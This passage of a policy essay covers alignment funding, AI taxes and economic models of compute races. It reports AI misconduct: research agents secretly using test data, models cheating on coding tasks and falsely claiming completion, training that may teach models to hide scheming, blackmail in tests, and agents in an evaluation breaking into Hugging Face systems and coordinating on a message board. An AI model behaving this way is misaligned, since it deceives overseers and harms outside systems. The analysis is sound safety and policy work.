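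Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of a November 2026 interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He expects that stopping models from cheating and building better graders will help for the next few generations. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks pressing ahead at full speed carries a 50% chance of disaster. Christiano wants to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment catch up, which would also give researchers more time.

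Several alignment approaches can together have a good chance of success even if each one will probably fail. Three independent approaches, each with a 30% chance, would give about a 66% chance that at least one works. But approaches that rely on the same assumptions can all fail together, and a developer has to know which one has worked before it trusts a superintelligence. Funding a fourth approach that would fail for different reasons may therefore be worth more than improving the first.

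Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, five agents surveyed earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour at a time, and saw how it scored on several safety tests. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. A final test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement was general.

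The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents did better on all seven after an average of about six hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Still, starting the agents from a human idea gave them no advantage, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The team caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including secret use of the test data, and excluded those runs.

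Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the hardest part of alignment, deciding whether a new system is safe enough to use, does not come with a score as the ten faults did. Nobody can check that decision by releasing a system that might be dangerous. The researchers, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending any sabotage. Training teaches agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

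Many studies by copies of one AI system may also be less reassuring than they seem. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that automation must fail, and their argument gives no reason to expect trouble with work like Chen's, where a test shows whether a result is right. Together, the two papers suggest that AI will soon do much of the measurable work cheaply. Funding for human researchers would then do more good if it went to better tests and to ways of checking judgements that no test can settle.

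### Will developers adopt it?

OpenAI already had protections that could have prevented the break-in. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when run with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its products. Its tools for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not applied any of these protections to the evaluation.

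The protections were off partly because of their expense and partly because, by blocking hacking, they would have spoiled an evaluation meant to measure how well the models could hack. Alignment researchers therefore need techniques that developers can leave on during research, or sandboxes strong enough to make those techniques unnecessary.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required monitoring for its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Many of the alignment methods it began to apply more widely had been in development well before the incident. In this case the obstacle was adoption, which more research would not have solved but a constraint requiring the protections could have.

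Anthropic is a more encouraging example. It has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic developed these methods itself, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that details of other companies' training may interfere with them. A technique from an outside researcher is harder to get adopted. Before funding one, a donor should ask which developer would use it and what that developer would have to give up.

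### Would somebody have done the work anyway?

Nielsen points out that companies pay for alignment because it sells products. On an optimistic view, this means alignment will spread by itself. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that says it has fixed a program when it hasn't, so companies have a reason to copy one another's techniques. Both training studies in the table came from frontier developers, which supports this view. If it is right, a tax credit for safety spending could waste public money as easily as a grant could waste a donor's.

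The argument works for faults that customers notice and dislike, but it is much weaker when a fault comes with something they want. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, observes that persistence makes OpenAI's models more useful for research and seems to make them more likely to hack. During the break-in, agents that worked longer on a task were more likely to find the message board and join in. OpenAI adds that users often want a model to find a clever shortcut, so trainers struggle to say where cheating begins. The main model in the attack also had no customers who could complain about it.

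Public funding for the field is now substantial. At Chen's rate of $150 an hour, the $200 million that Canada and Germany committed to LawZero would pay for about 1.3 million hours of research, or more than 700 people for a year, if none of it went to compute. Independent checking seems to have far fewer resources. Three people carried out the outside investigation of an incident that Cotra considers far worse than any earlier public case, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for it. Companies have little commercial reason to fund critics they cannot control, so a donation to independent checking is less likely to replace money they would have spent anyway than a donation to make chatbots more honest.

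### Capability spillover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Nielsen blames for helping to start the race, is the standard example of capability spillover. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. Patel credits Christiano with inventing the method while he led alignment work at OpenAI. The method trains for safety and usefulness together, since people prefer answers that are both harmless and helpful.

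Defenders can reply that companies had every reason to invent something similar, so the research brought commercial chatbots forward only slightly, if at all. But if the technique was coming anyway, its inventors also deserve little credit for the safety it provided. A better defence is that spillover varies from project to project. A method that keeps agents working reliably through long tasks is valuable to anyone building more powerful agents. A test for hidden deception, or a demonstration that a company's safety argument contains a mistake, is much less useful to them.

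Automated research could make spillover worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers who want to make AI more capable can usually measure their progress, while alignment researchers often can't. AI agents that propose a method, test it and try again should therefore help capabilities researchers sooner. Chen's team released the code for its automated researchers, and much of that design would work as well with capability tests as with safety tests. A donor who supports such tools should consider whether publishing them would help alignment more than it would help the race to build more capable AI.

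### Hidden warnings

Some critics fear that removing visible faults will make AI look safer than it is, and the developers partly agree. OpenAI says that training against scheming may eliminate it or teach a model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. Anthropic saw a milder form of the problem when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such narrow fixes risky because they weaken a test without making the model much safer.

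Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a July 2026 paper that addresses this fear. Frontier models visibly misbehave less than they used to, but the paper found that the training that developers use on their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they think a grader rewards. This is worrying because a model could then behave well for as long as it expected to be graded.

Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on July 9 that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. OpenAI's agents had rebuilt their message board the day before. These facts are compatible, because Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the attack and Apollo's comparison with other models did not establish that Sol was harmless. But a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence of what thousands of agents, mostly running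 on another model, may do together.

The sensible response is to keep some tests out of training. If developers train a model on one set of situations and test it on another, an improvement is stronger evidence of real progress, and the second set can still reveal problems. Developers can also avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that training is less likely to teach it to hide its intentions there. Donors can make both practices a condition of funding.

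Leaving faults visible would not be enough, because somebody has to respond to them. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The critics are right that bad alignment work can hide a warning, but a policy of waiting for clear warnings depends on companies acting on them, and companies have already ignored some.

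### Access to company models

sammyboiz's objection that outsiders can contribute little has some force. For the 2025 study of scheming, Apollo needed to read the models' hidden reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it limited access for the duration of the project. OpenAI also agreed the scope of the outside investigation into the break-in. The investigators could study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely from July 7 to 13. They could not assess the company's safeguards or its plans for fixing them, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that week.

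Much useful work needs less access. Chen's agents mostly trained small models that anyone can download. They also succeeded on models a few times larger, but that is weak evidence about frontier systems, which are far larger still. Lynch and colleagues found failures in commercial models by watching them act in simulated workplaces. Outsiders can also develop theory, build tests and criticise published safety claims. But they need a company's help to inspect an unreleased model or find out which part of its training caused it to cheat.

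METR wants companies to record incidents like the one involving Hugging Face systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies. For now, outside researchers get access only if the company consents. Before funding outside research, a donor should find out whether the project needs that consent and what the researchers will do if the company withdraws it.

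## Set a tax on frontier developers

OpenAI left its protections off during the July evaluation partly because they were expensive. A tax could change such decisions only if companies paid less when they took more care. Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 would not reward care in this way, because their sponsors wanted to raise money, protect jobs or give the public a share of the profits.

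In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) advise governments to decide a tax's purpose first, since everything else depends on it. A tax can discourage a harmful activity, compensate its victims, or pay for oversight. They include catastrophic risk among the AI harms a tax might address, because developers keep the profits from more powerful models while everyone bears the danger. They also consider taxes practical, because governments already know how to collect them and Congress can pass them by a simple majority.

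### What the 2026 bills are for

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious bill in June. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales, and companies that reached it later would also pay. A company with other businesses would have to separate out its AI business so that the public received a share only of that.

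Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them.

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The commissioners' votes might achieve that, but the tax itself would not. Once the public owns half of a company, it bears half the cost of the next training run and receives half the profit, so a run that was worth doing before is still worth doing. The commissioners might hesitate to block a dangerous but profitable model when voters expected a payment every year. If the companies paid too little in dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make those payments, and it would lose voting power with every sale.

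Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would handicap American companies and drive work abroad.

Representative Greg Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), followed in August. It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The tax would start at 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Casar's office says the money would create jobs in housing, infrastructure and care (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). A company that used a freely downloadable model to cut its workforce costs would pay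 the tax itself.

In The American Prospect, Casar said the tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million a year at the starting rates. It would owe the same whether its models were safe or dangerous, so the tax would give it no reason to make them safer.

Other proposals would tax data centres. *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a plan to create a new excise tax and remove some tax breaks. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on data centres' energy use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes such plans as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data centres' electricity, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first in the country.

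*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees to a tax on layoffs, but none is a charge for the risk of training a particular model. Taxes on chips and electricity would make compute more expensive and might slow frontier developers slightly, but only as a side effect. Legislators who mainly fear loss of control would therefore have to write a different bill.

### What to tax, and who should pay

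A tax meant to prevent loss of control has to apply to unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the agents in the July break-in. This rules out several popular tax designs.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on token sales. It would apply only to final consumers' use, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax is meant to replace the revenue that governments lose when AI takes people's jobs, and a sales tax suits that purpose because it raises money wherever people use AI, even in countries without data centres. It would raise nothing from a model that its developer has not released.

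Revenue taxes have the same gap, and profit taxes have a larger one. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to deal with the risks of very large models, but concede that this would not distinguish harmful uses from good ones.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) targets the danger more directly by proposing a tax of T = R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. A developer would pay nothing on a perfectly aligned system and hand over all the revenue from a completely misaligned one. The formula rewards safety directly, but someone has to measure M. Lowering the score by 0.1 would save $1 billion on a system earning $10 billion, which gives the developer a powerful incentive to train the system to pass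 the test. Models can already recognise many tests, so a lower score might not mean a safer system. The tax would also miss unreleased models, because R would be zero.

A tax on training compute covers models that never reach the public. Irwin and colleagues, who prefer to tax tokens, acknowledge that FLOP may be easier to audit. They object that a developer who makes its software twice as efficient pays half the tax for an equally valuable model. That model may also be just as dangerous, so the objection applies to catastrophic risk too. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that a government agency adjust for this by multiplying FLOP by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The agency would have to keep revising its estimate, and developers would have a strong incentive to hide their best efficiency improvements.

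Compute is a measure of how large a project is, but not of how carefully the developer runs it. A flat tax on compute charges careful and careless developers the same rate, and it makes safety training and monitoring more expensive, since these use compute too. Exempting safety work would help, but it would tempt developers to label other work as safety work.

The developer should owe the tax because it decides the size of the run and which protections to use. Faivre and Cen warn that if the tax fell only on rented compute, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. The tax should therefore cover all the compute in a run, and the data centre's operator could report the amount. A minimum size would spare small businesses that adapt existing models, though developers might then split large projects to stay below it.

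### How high the rate should be

For a training run, the corrective rate is the expected harm to others, less whatever the developer already expects to pay in damages:

**T = (Δp × H) − L**

Here Δp is the run's added probability of catastrophe, H is the harm to everyone outside the company, and L is the company's expected liability.

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) shows why this works even when nobody knows the true harm. Society wants the company to minimise the sum of its safety spending and the expected harm. Without a tax, the company counts its own spending and only part of the harm. If the tax charges it for the rest, the company minimises the same total as society. The government doesn't need to know what each safeguard costs, because the company knows and will buy every safeguard that costs less than the tax it saves.

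Suppose a training run adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm (both numbers are invented). The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion.

Liability covers little of this. If the company has $500 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected liability is at most 0.1% of that, or $500 million. The corrective tax is therefore still at least $9.5 billion. Without the tax, the company would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk, because it would save itself only $500 million, even though it would spare everyone else an expected loss of $10 billion.

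Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance doesn't solve it if the damage would bankrupt the insurers too, and in the worst catastrophe there would be no court left to award damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents linked to the larger danger. Trout doubts this would work, because suitable accidents may be hard to find and courts' estimates would vary widely. A company might also decide its money is better spent on lawyers than on safety.

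Ignoring the small deduction for liability, a $10 billion tax on a run of 10²⁷ FLOP comes to $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it ran at 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour to rent, 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost about $1.40 and the whole run about $1.4 billion, so the tax would be about seven times the cost of the compute. The multiple would be higher with newer chips, which do more computation per dollar.

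| Added chance of catastrophe | Tax on the run | Tax per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Tax compared with the compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $1 | 0.7 times |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 | 7 times |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 | 70 times |

A tenfold error in the risk estimate can therefore turn an affordable tax into a prohibitive one, or the reverse. If the company expects to gain $20 billion from the run after its costs, it would still profit under the first two taxes but not the third. The error also distorts spending on safety, because a safeguard that halves the risk is worth up to $5 billion to a company under the middle tax but only $500 million under the lowest.

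Estimates of the harm are just as uncertain. If extinction killed eight billion people and each life were valued at only $1 million, the harm would be $8,000 trillion, and a 0.1% risk would justify a tax of $8 trillion. That is more than Sanders's office thinks half of the largest American AI companies are worth. Nobody could pay it, so people who think the next training run could realistically cause extinction are in effect asking for a ban.

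Taxing added risk is also difficult when companies are racing. If two companies are each about to start a run that would be enough to create the same danger, neither run adds any risk, because the other would create it anyway. A tax calculated separately for each company would then be zero for both, although the two runs together create the whole risk. The government has to estimate the danger from the group and divide the tax among its members.

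### When a cap is better than a tax

A tax sets the price of compute and lets companies decide how much to use, while a cap sets the amount, whatever it costs them. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares the two approaches. One of its examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price would bring in the cheapest planes, but too few might come, which would be disastrous. Ordering airlines to provide the flights would be less efficient but safer.

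Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, restated the general rule: use a price when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and a quantity when it is steeper. For AI, the marginal benefit is the harm avoided by giving up one more unit of compute, and the marginal cost is what the company loses by giving it up. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap, which can be written as

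**Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²**

where σ² measures the government's uncertainty about companies' marginal costs, C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, and B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, which is negative. If σ² is 4, C″ is 1 and B″ is −0.5, Δ is +1 and the tax is better. If B″ is −3, Δ is −4 and the cap is better.

If every additional 10²⁶ FLOP adds about the same danger, a company that uses somewhat more compute than the government expected does limited damage and pays tax on the extra compute. But if the danger jumps above a certain amount of compute, a company that values compute more than the government expected may pay the tax and exceed that threshold, which a cap would prevent.

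Bourany notes that uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore doesn't by itself favour a cap over a tax, since the government needs an estimate of the danger to set either one.

Kaplow and Shavell think Weitzman's rule overstates the case for caps because it assumes that the government must choose a single tax rate. The rate could instead rise with the danger, for example from $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP in small runs to $100 in the largest. They point out that a cap is an extreme version of this schedule, with no tax below the limit and one too high to pay above it. Their argument is strongest for a single company. When several companies create a danger together, none can know its correct rate until the others have acted, and Kaplow and Shavell defend taxes in that case partly through informal judgement.

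A tax also works badly if the companies most willing to pay are the most dangerous, because they carry on while safer companies cut back. Another paper called *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) studies a regulator who knows the average harm from a product but not which buyers cause most of it. A ceiling on quantity gives the best result in the worst case, even if the regulator can choose any tax schedule. A uniform tax can be better when the regulator knows how demand and harm are related. Kang's examples are vaccines and guns rather than AI, but the developer most eager to train a huge model may likewise be the one that takes its risks least seriously.

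The case for a cap is therefore strong for the largest runs, where the danger may rise abruptly at an unknown point. A tax is better for smaller runs, because mistakes do less harm and a cap would block more useful work. A government can combine the two by charging a fee that rises with the size of the run and requiring permission for runs above a set size.

Tradable permits are another combination. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes them to make AI more efficient and sustainable. A version designed to prevent catastrophe would also have to limit the size of each training run, or a company could buy enough permits to train one enormous model.

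### Fees for government indemnity

Trout proposes a way to set the fee without relying on officials alone for the estimate. Developers above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the cost of a disaster too large for any insurer.

The United States already runs such a scheme for nuclear power, but Trout thinks its fees do little for safety. The government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. A flat tax on compute has the same defect.

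In Trout's scheme, officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely each one was. The experts would include developers, who know things that outsiders don't, but independent specialists would far outnumber them. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The scheme pays more for answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. If they predict that 10% of the group will put a risk above 1%, and 30% actually do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

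Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, fining developers that collude, and rewarding people who report collusion.

Experts who answer the survey honestly will still report the wrong risk if they share a mistaken assumption, and nobody can check a 0.1% chance of catastrophe against a record of past catastrophes. Trout is confident in the theory but wants more experiments.

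Trout's sample question has a further problem. It covers only how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute, so the answers would produce one price for everyone. To reward a careful developer, the survey would have to cover that developer's own safeguards, and the experts would need enough access to judge them. With that addition, the indemnity fee is the best design here for reducing catastrophic risk, because it charges developers for danger and covers models that never go on sale. The fee is meant to make developers more careful beforehand, though Trout admits it can't compensate anyone for extinction.

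### Credits for safety spending

A government could instead reward safety by giving developers a tax credit for part of what they spend on it. If a company already planned to spend $100 million on alignment, a 50% credit would cost the public $50 million and might change nothing. Paying only for spending above the previous year's level would reduce the waste. A credit against income tax would not immediately help companies that make no profit. To help them sooner, it would have to count against the compute fee, or the government would have to pay it in cash.

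The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research, since a company can easily apply that label to work it does for profit. Basing credits on results would avoid rewarding work for its label. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Keeping the tests secret would make that harder. If outside evaluators concluded that a safeguard had halved the risk of the run in the example, the developer's $10 billion fee should fall by $5 billion, regardless of what the safeguard cost.

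| Tax or credit | Main aim | Covers an unreleased model? | Does a safer developer pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's tax on tokens or revenue | Jobs | No, unless the developer has other AI sales | No |
| Sanders's tax on stock | Public ownership and income | Only through the commissioners' votes | No |
| Taxes on data centres | Revenue and local costs | Yes, but indirectly | No |
| Flat tax on training compute | Slower growth of frontier models | Yes | No, unless it trains smaller models |
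| Indemnity fee | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, if experts judge each developer's safeguards |
| Credit for safety spending | More safety work | Yes, if it counts against a fee on training | It pays less for spending more, whatever the result |

### Using the revenue

A corrective tax discourages dangerous training even if the government wastes the money. Spending the money well on alignment research adds a second benefit, and could give advocates of constraint and of alignment research a reason to support the same law.

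Trout would use the tax revenue to match developers' own contributions to safety research through a method called quadratic financing. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million and no public money. The method favours research that several companies find useful, which one company might not pay for because its rivals would benefit too. It suits independent checking less well, so some of the money should go to that work directly.

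Oversight also needs money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at most $10 million in the 2026 budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's centre for testing AI. A single $10 billion fee would fund the center at that level for a thousand years. But unless the law reserves the money for safety, a later government can spend it elsewhere. A government that came to rely on the fees might also hesitate to stop the training that produced them, so they should not pay for pensions or other permanent commitments.

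### Objections: measurement, prices and innovation

Critics say that governments can't measure what they would be taxing, which is partly true even of tokens. Casar replies that companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Irwin and colleagues are less optimistic about their own proposal, because companies can underreport tokens and some tokens never appear in a model's visible answers. For now, reliable checks would require access to the inside of the models. Compute is easier to measure, since cloud providers already record how much their customers use and whether it goes to training a model or running one.

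The risk is much harder to measure. But charging nothing also relies on an estimate, that the run endangers nobody else. Kaplow and Shavell propose basing the tax on the best available estimate of expected harm and revising it as evidence arrives. That is reasonable when the errors are small, but when informed estimates differ a hundredfold, there is a case for a ceiling as well as a tax.

Another objection is that companies will pass the tax on to their customers. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI now. Faivre and Cen reply that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, so that people buy less of what causes the harm. That reply suits a token tax better than a fee on training. Once a company has trained a model, the fee is a fixed cost that doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer. Competition may then leave investors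 paying much of it, at least until companies train fewer models and prices rise. Investors are the right people to bear the cost of a tax meant to discourage dangerous training.

The most serious objection is that a tax could reduce innovation. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that inventive companies tend to move to countries with lower taxes, and that higher rates reduce the number of patents. They rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax. The comparison is fair, but a tax can't make frontier development less dangerous without affecting it. The tax is meant to prevent some training, so some of the loss is intended, provided that the work doesn't move abroad or to a rival.

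A corrective tax can still be too high if the government doesn't subtract a model's benefits to people who never pay for the model. If the run in the example would also produce medical discoveries worth $4 billion to outsiders, the fee should fall from $10 billion to $6 billion. Developers will tend to overestimate such benefits, so the government should have independent experts estimate them too, and should lower the fee only for benefits that the public would lose if the developer trained a smaller model or waited.

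## Predict how competing developers respond to higher costs

A corrective tax gives a company with no rivals a reason to take more care, but a company in a race might keep its pace and cut back on safety instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a model for more testing already risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. A tax on compute can ease this problem or worsen it.

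### A model of compute prices

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between firms to build a new AI system. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster harms every firm, and none of them wins the prize.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xₚ, Xₛ | Compute a firm spends on performance and on safety |
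| r | Price of a unit of compute, which a tax would raise |
| p, s | The performance and safety the firm achieves |
| B, A | How productive the firm is at performance and at safety |
| β, α | How quickly performance and safety grow with compute |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance rises |
| q | The firm's chance of winning |
| σ | The chance that no firm causes a disaster |
| d | The firm's loss in a disaster, if the prize is worth 1 |
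| u | The firm's expected payoff |

Compute produces performance and safety as follows:

**p = B × Xₚ^β**

**s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ**

A high θ means a high alignment cost, because every gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. The firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of all the firms' performance added together. Safety is measured as odds, so s = 9 means nine to one against the firm causing a disaster, or a 90% chance that it doesn't. In general that chance is s/(1 + s), and multiplying it across all the firms gives σ. The payoff is

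**u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)**

The firm wins the prize if it comes first and nobody causes a disaster. It loses d if somebody causes one, and it pays for its compute either way. In another version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When a higher price makes identical firms safer

If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When θβ is larger than α, doubling both makes the system less safe, because the added performance lowers safety by more than the added safety compute raises it. A tax that makes firms buy less of both should then improve safety.

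Firms can also change the mix, so the argument needs one more step. At the point where neither of two identical firms wants to change its spending, an extra unit of either kind of compute is worth exactly its price. That gives

**rXₛ = ασ(½ + d) ÷ (1 + s)**

**rXₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d) ÷ (1 + s)]**

The ½ is each firm's chance of winning, and the ¼ reflects how much a small gain in performance improves that chance when the firms are level. Substituting both amounts into the equation for safety leaves

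**s ÷ g(s) = r^(θβ − α)**

where g(s) collects the constants and everything else that depends on s. If α is at most ½ and θ isn't negative, the left side rises with s. A higher price therefore makes firms safer when θβ is greater than α, and less safe when it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues write the same condition as θ > α/β. They tested it numerically over many values instead of proving it. (One sentence in their introduction states it backwards.)

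To stay equally safe while its performance compute grows tenfold, a firm needs 10^(θβ/α) times as much safety compute. If that factor is more than ten, safety has lower returns to scale than performance, and expensive compute helps. If it is less than ten, cheap compute helps.

In a worked example, two firms have α = β = ½, B = 1 and d = ½, and the compute price starts at 1. If A is 0.906 when θ is 2, and 23.9 when θ is 0.5, the odds are nine to one against each firm causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%, in both cases.

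| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compute needed if performance compute grows tenfold | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| Risk of disaster at the start | 19% | 19% |
| Risk if all compute costs four times as much | 16.5% | 23.2% |
| Risk if only performance compute costs four times as much | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Risk if alignment research doubles A | 16.5% | 12.5% |

When θ is 2 and all compute becomes four times as expensive, the firms cut safety compute by 78% and performance compute by 60%. Even so, their odds of being safe rise to 10.6 to one, because less capable systems are much easier to control. When θ is 0.5, they cut safety compute by 71% and performance compute by 78%. Their odds still fall to 7.1 to one, because weaker systems are only slightly easier to make safe and the firms have lost most of their safety compute.

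Taxing only performance compute avoids this problem. It reduces risk in both columns, and would do so for any θ above zero. This supports a fee that falls as a developer's safeguards improve, such as the indemnity fee. A simple exemption for safety compute is harder to enforce because, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, regulators can detect and count compute much more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.

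Alignment research also reduces the risk in both columns, but the firms offset some of the benefit by competing harder, especially when θ was 2. If they had not reacted, doubling A would have cut the risk to about 10%. Research could also lower θ by producing methods that keep working as systems become more capable. That would make everyone safer, but it could also make a helpful compute tax harmful, so a government should review the tax when alignment methods improve.

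### Unequal firms and different attitudes to disaster

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% if one firm can buy compute cheaply enough and its rivals can't. The favoured firm is so far ahead that it can focus on safety. A small advantage can be worse than none, because firms that are slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were playing a game, though, and a company's board might be more careful.

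A government that can give only a modest discount has to choose which firm gets it. Suppose one firm is better at turning compute into performance. If θ is high, helping that leader is safer than helping its rival, because the leader faces less pressure. If θ is low and either firm can cause a disaster, helping the rival is safer, because a wider gap would push the rival to cut corners. In one of the paper's illustrations with a high θ, giving neither firm a discount was safest.

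A tax exemption for smaller developers works much like a discount for firms that are behind. It may protect competition, but when θ is high it can bring those firms close enough to the leader to make the race more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues found that whether a government should favour the more cautious firm depends on why that firm is cautious. If it thinks safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, helping the cautious firm is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two firms' beliefs are closer, helping the cautious firm can reduce safety.

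Now suppose the cautious firm simply expects to lose more in a disaster. For many values in the model, it is then safer to help its less worried rival, because the rival would respond to a disadvantage by taking more risks, while the cautious firm would keep most of its safeguards even if it fell behind. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to reward the most responsible company, and it would be a poor basis for policy, since a company could earn money by seeming reckless. A discount should therefore depend on what a company does rather than on what its leaders believe. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that a discount for passing a safety audit would probably work much better.

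### The prize and the number of rivals

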